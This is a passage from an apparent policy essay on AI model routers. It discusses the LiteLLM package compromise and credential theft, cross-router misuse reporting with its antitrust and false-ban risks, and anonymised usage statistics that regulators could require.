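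NHS England Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* reports that PyPI blocked the malicious versions after just under three hours. At its average rate, LiteLLM would be downloaded about 400,000 times in that period, though many of those downloads would have been of older versions. Comparitech gives an estimate of 500,000 stolen credentials. The malware could have gone unnoticed for much longer, but a bug in it crashed some of the computers it infected.

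Publishing LiteLLM's source code did not protect its users. VPN Central's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials* reports that the malicious code was in the finished packages but not in the public repository. Holding keys separately didn't help either, because the organisations had all installed the same software. A breach at a marketplace router could be worse, because the router stores many customers' keys in one place.

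Stolen keys also defeat identity checks, because the thief uses an account that an honest customer verified. At a minimum, a router should store only a confirmation that a customer passed the check and leave the identity documents with a specialist verification company.

### Shared misuse reports

A router that closes an account because the user was planning an attack could warn the developers and other routers. The warning might contain a payment fingerprint, the type of misuse and the models involved, but not the user's full history. This would make it harder for the user to switch services, and it could connect parts of a project that someone had divided between developers.

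*US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) describes a similar American bill, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. Routers could be added to such a scheme at little cost. If a router sent 100 reports a month and each took one person a day to prepare, its operator would need about five people for the work.

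Competitors that share information about customers risk breaking antitrust law, even if they mean well. Egan and Heim recommend that the US government publish guidance on what cloud companies may exchange, and companies that run routers would need the same kind of guidance. Without it, large companies could agree on standards that their smaller rivals can't meet, or treat a competitor's customers as suspicious.

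Errors would also do more damage if companies copied each other's bans. Suppose five companies, each with 10 million customers and no customers in common, wrongly ban one customer in 10,000. If each company acted only on its own bans, 5,000 people would be shut out of one service each. If every company copied the others' bans, the same 5,000 people would be shut out of all five. A company that receives a report should therefore review the account, and should ban it automatically only for a short list of serious, confirmed offences. The person should normally be told and be able to appeal.

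Amazon's part in the June order shows why the standard of evidence matters. If Anthropic's account is right, a report about a minor weakness led the government to withdraw a model from hundreds of millions of people. Except in an emergency, the developer should get any report about its model, with enough detail to repeat the test, before a government acts on it.

### Statistics for public bodies

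A government could require large routers to supply figures on AI use that include no names or prompts. For each model, a router would report monthly tokens, requests and paying accounts, and the share of tokens used by the model's ten largest accounts. After a safety warning about a model, it would also report how many accounts stopped using it. OpenRouter already has these records, so a few analysts could probably do the work.

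These figures would help safety agencies decide which models to test and learn whether warnings work, though they wouldn't stop anyone from misusing AI. Collecting them also doesn't require the router to be a chokepoint, because customers would have little reason to leave over a monthly total, while many might leave if they had to show a passport.

Routers would object that the figures reveal commercial secrets, such as how much a new model depends on one customer. Officials might also use the figures for other purposes, such as pressuring a router that sells many Chinese models. American law already allows official statistical agencies to collect company data under a promise to use it only for statistics. Routers' data could have the same protection if a statistical agency kept the company-level records and gave the safety agency only totals by model.

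The requirement should also cover developers' own APIs and the cloud catalogues, with everyone counting tokens the same way. Otherwise the government would have detailed information about OpenRouter's unusual customers and little about anyone else. A threshold of a trillion tokens a day would include OpenRouter and Google's API but exempt a small router such as b.ai, which handled less than 2% of that on its busiest day.
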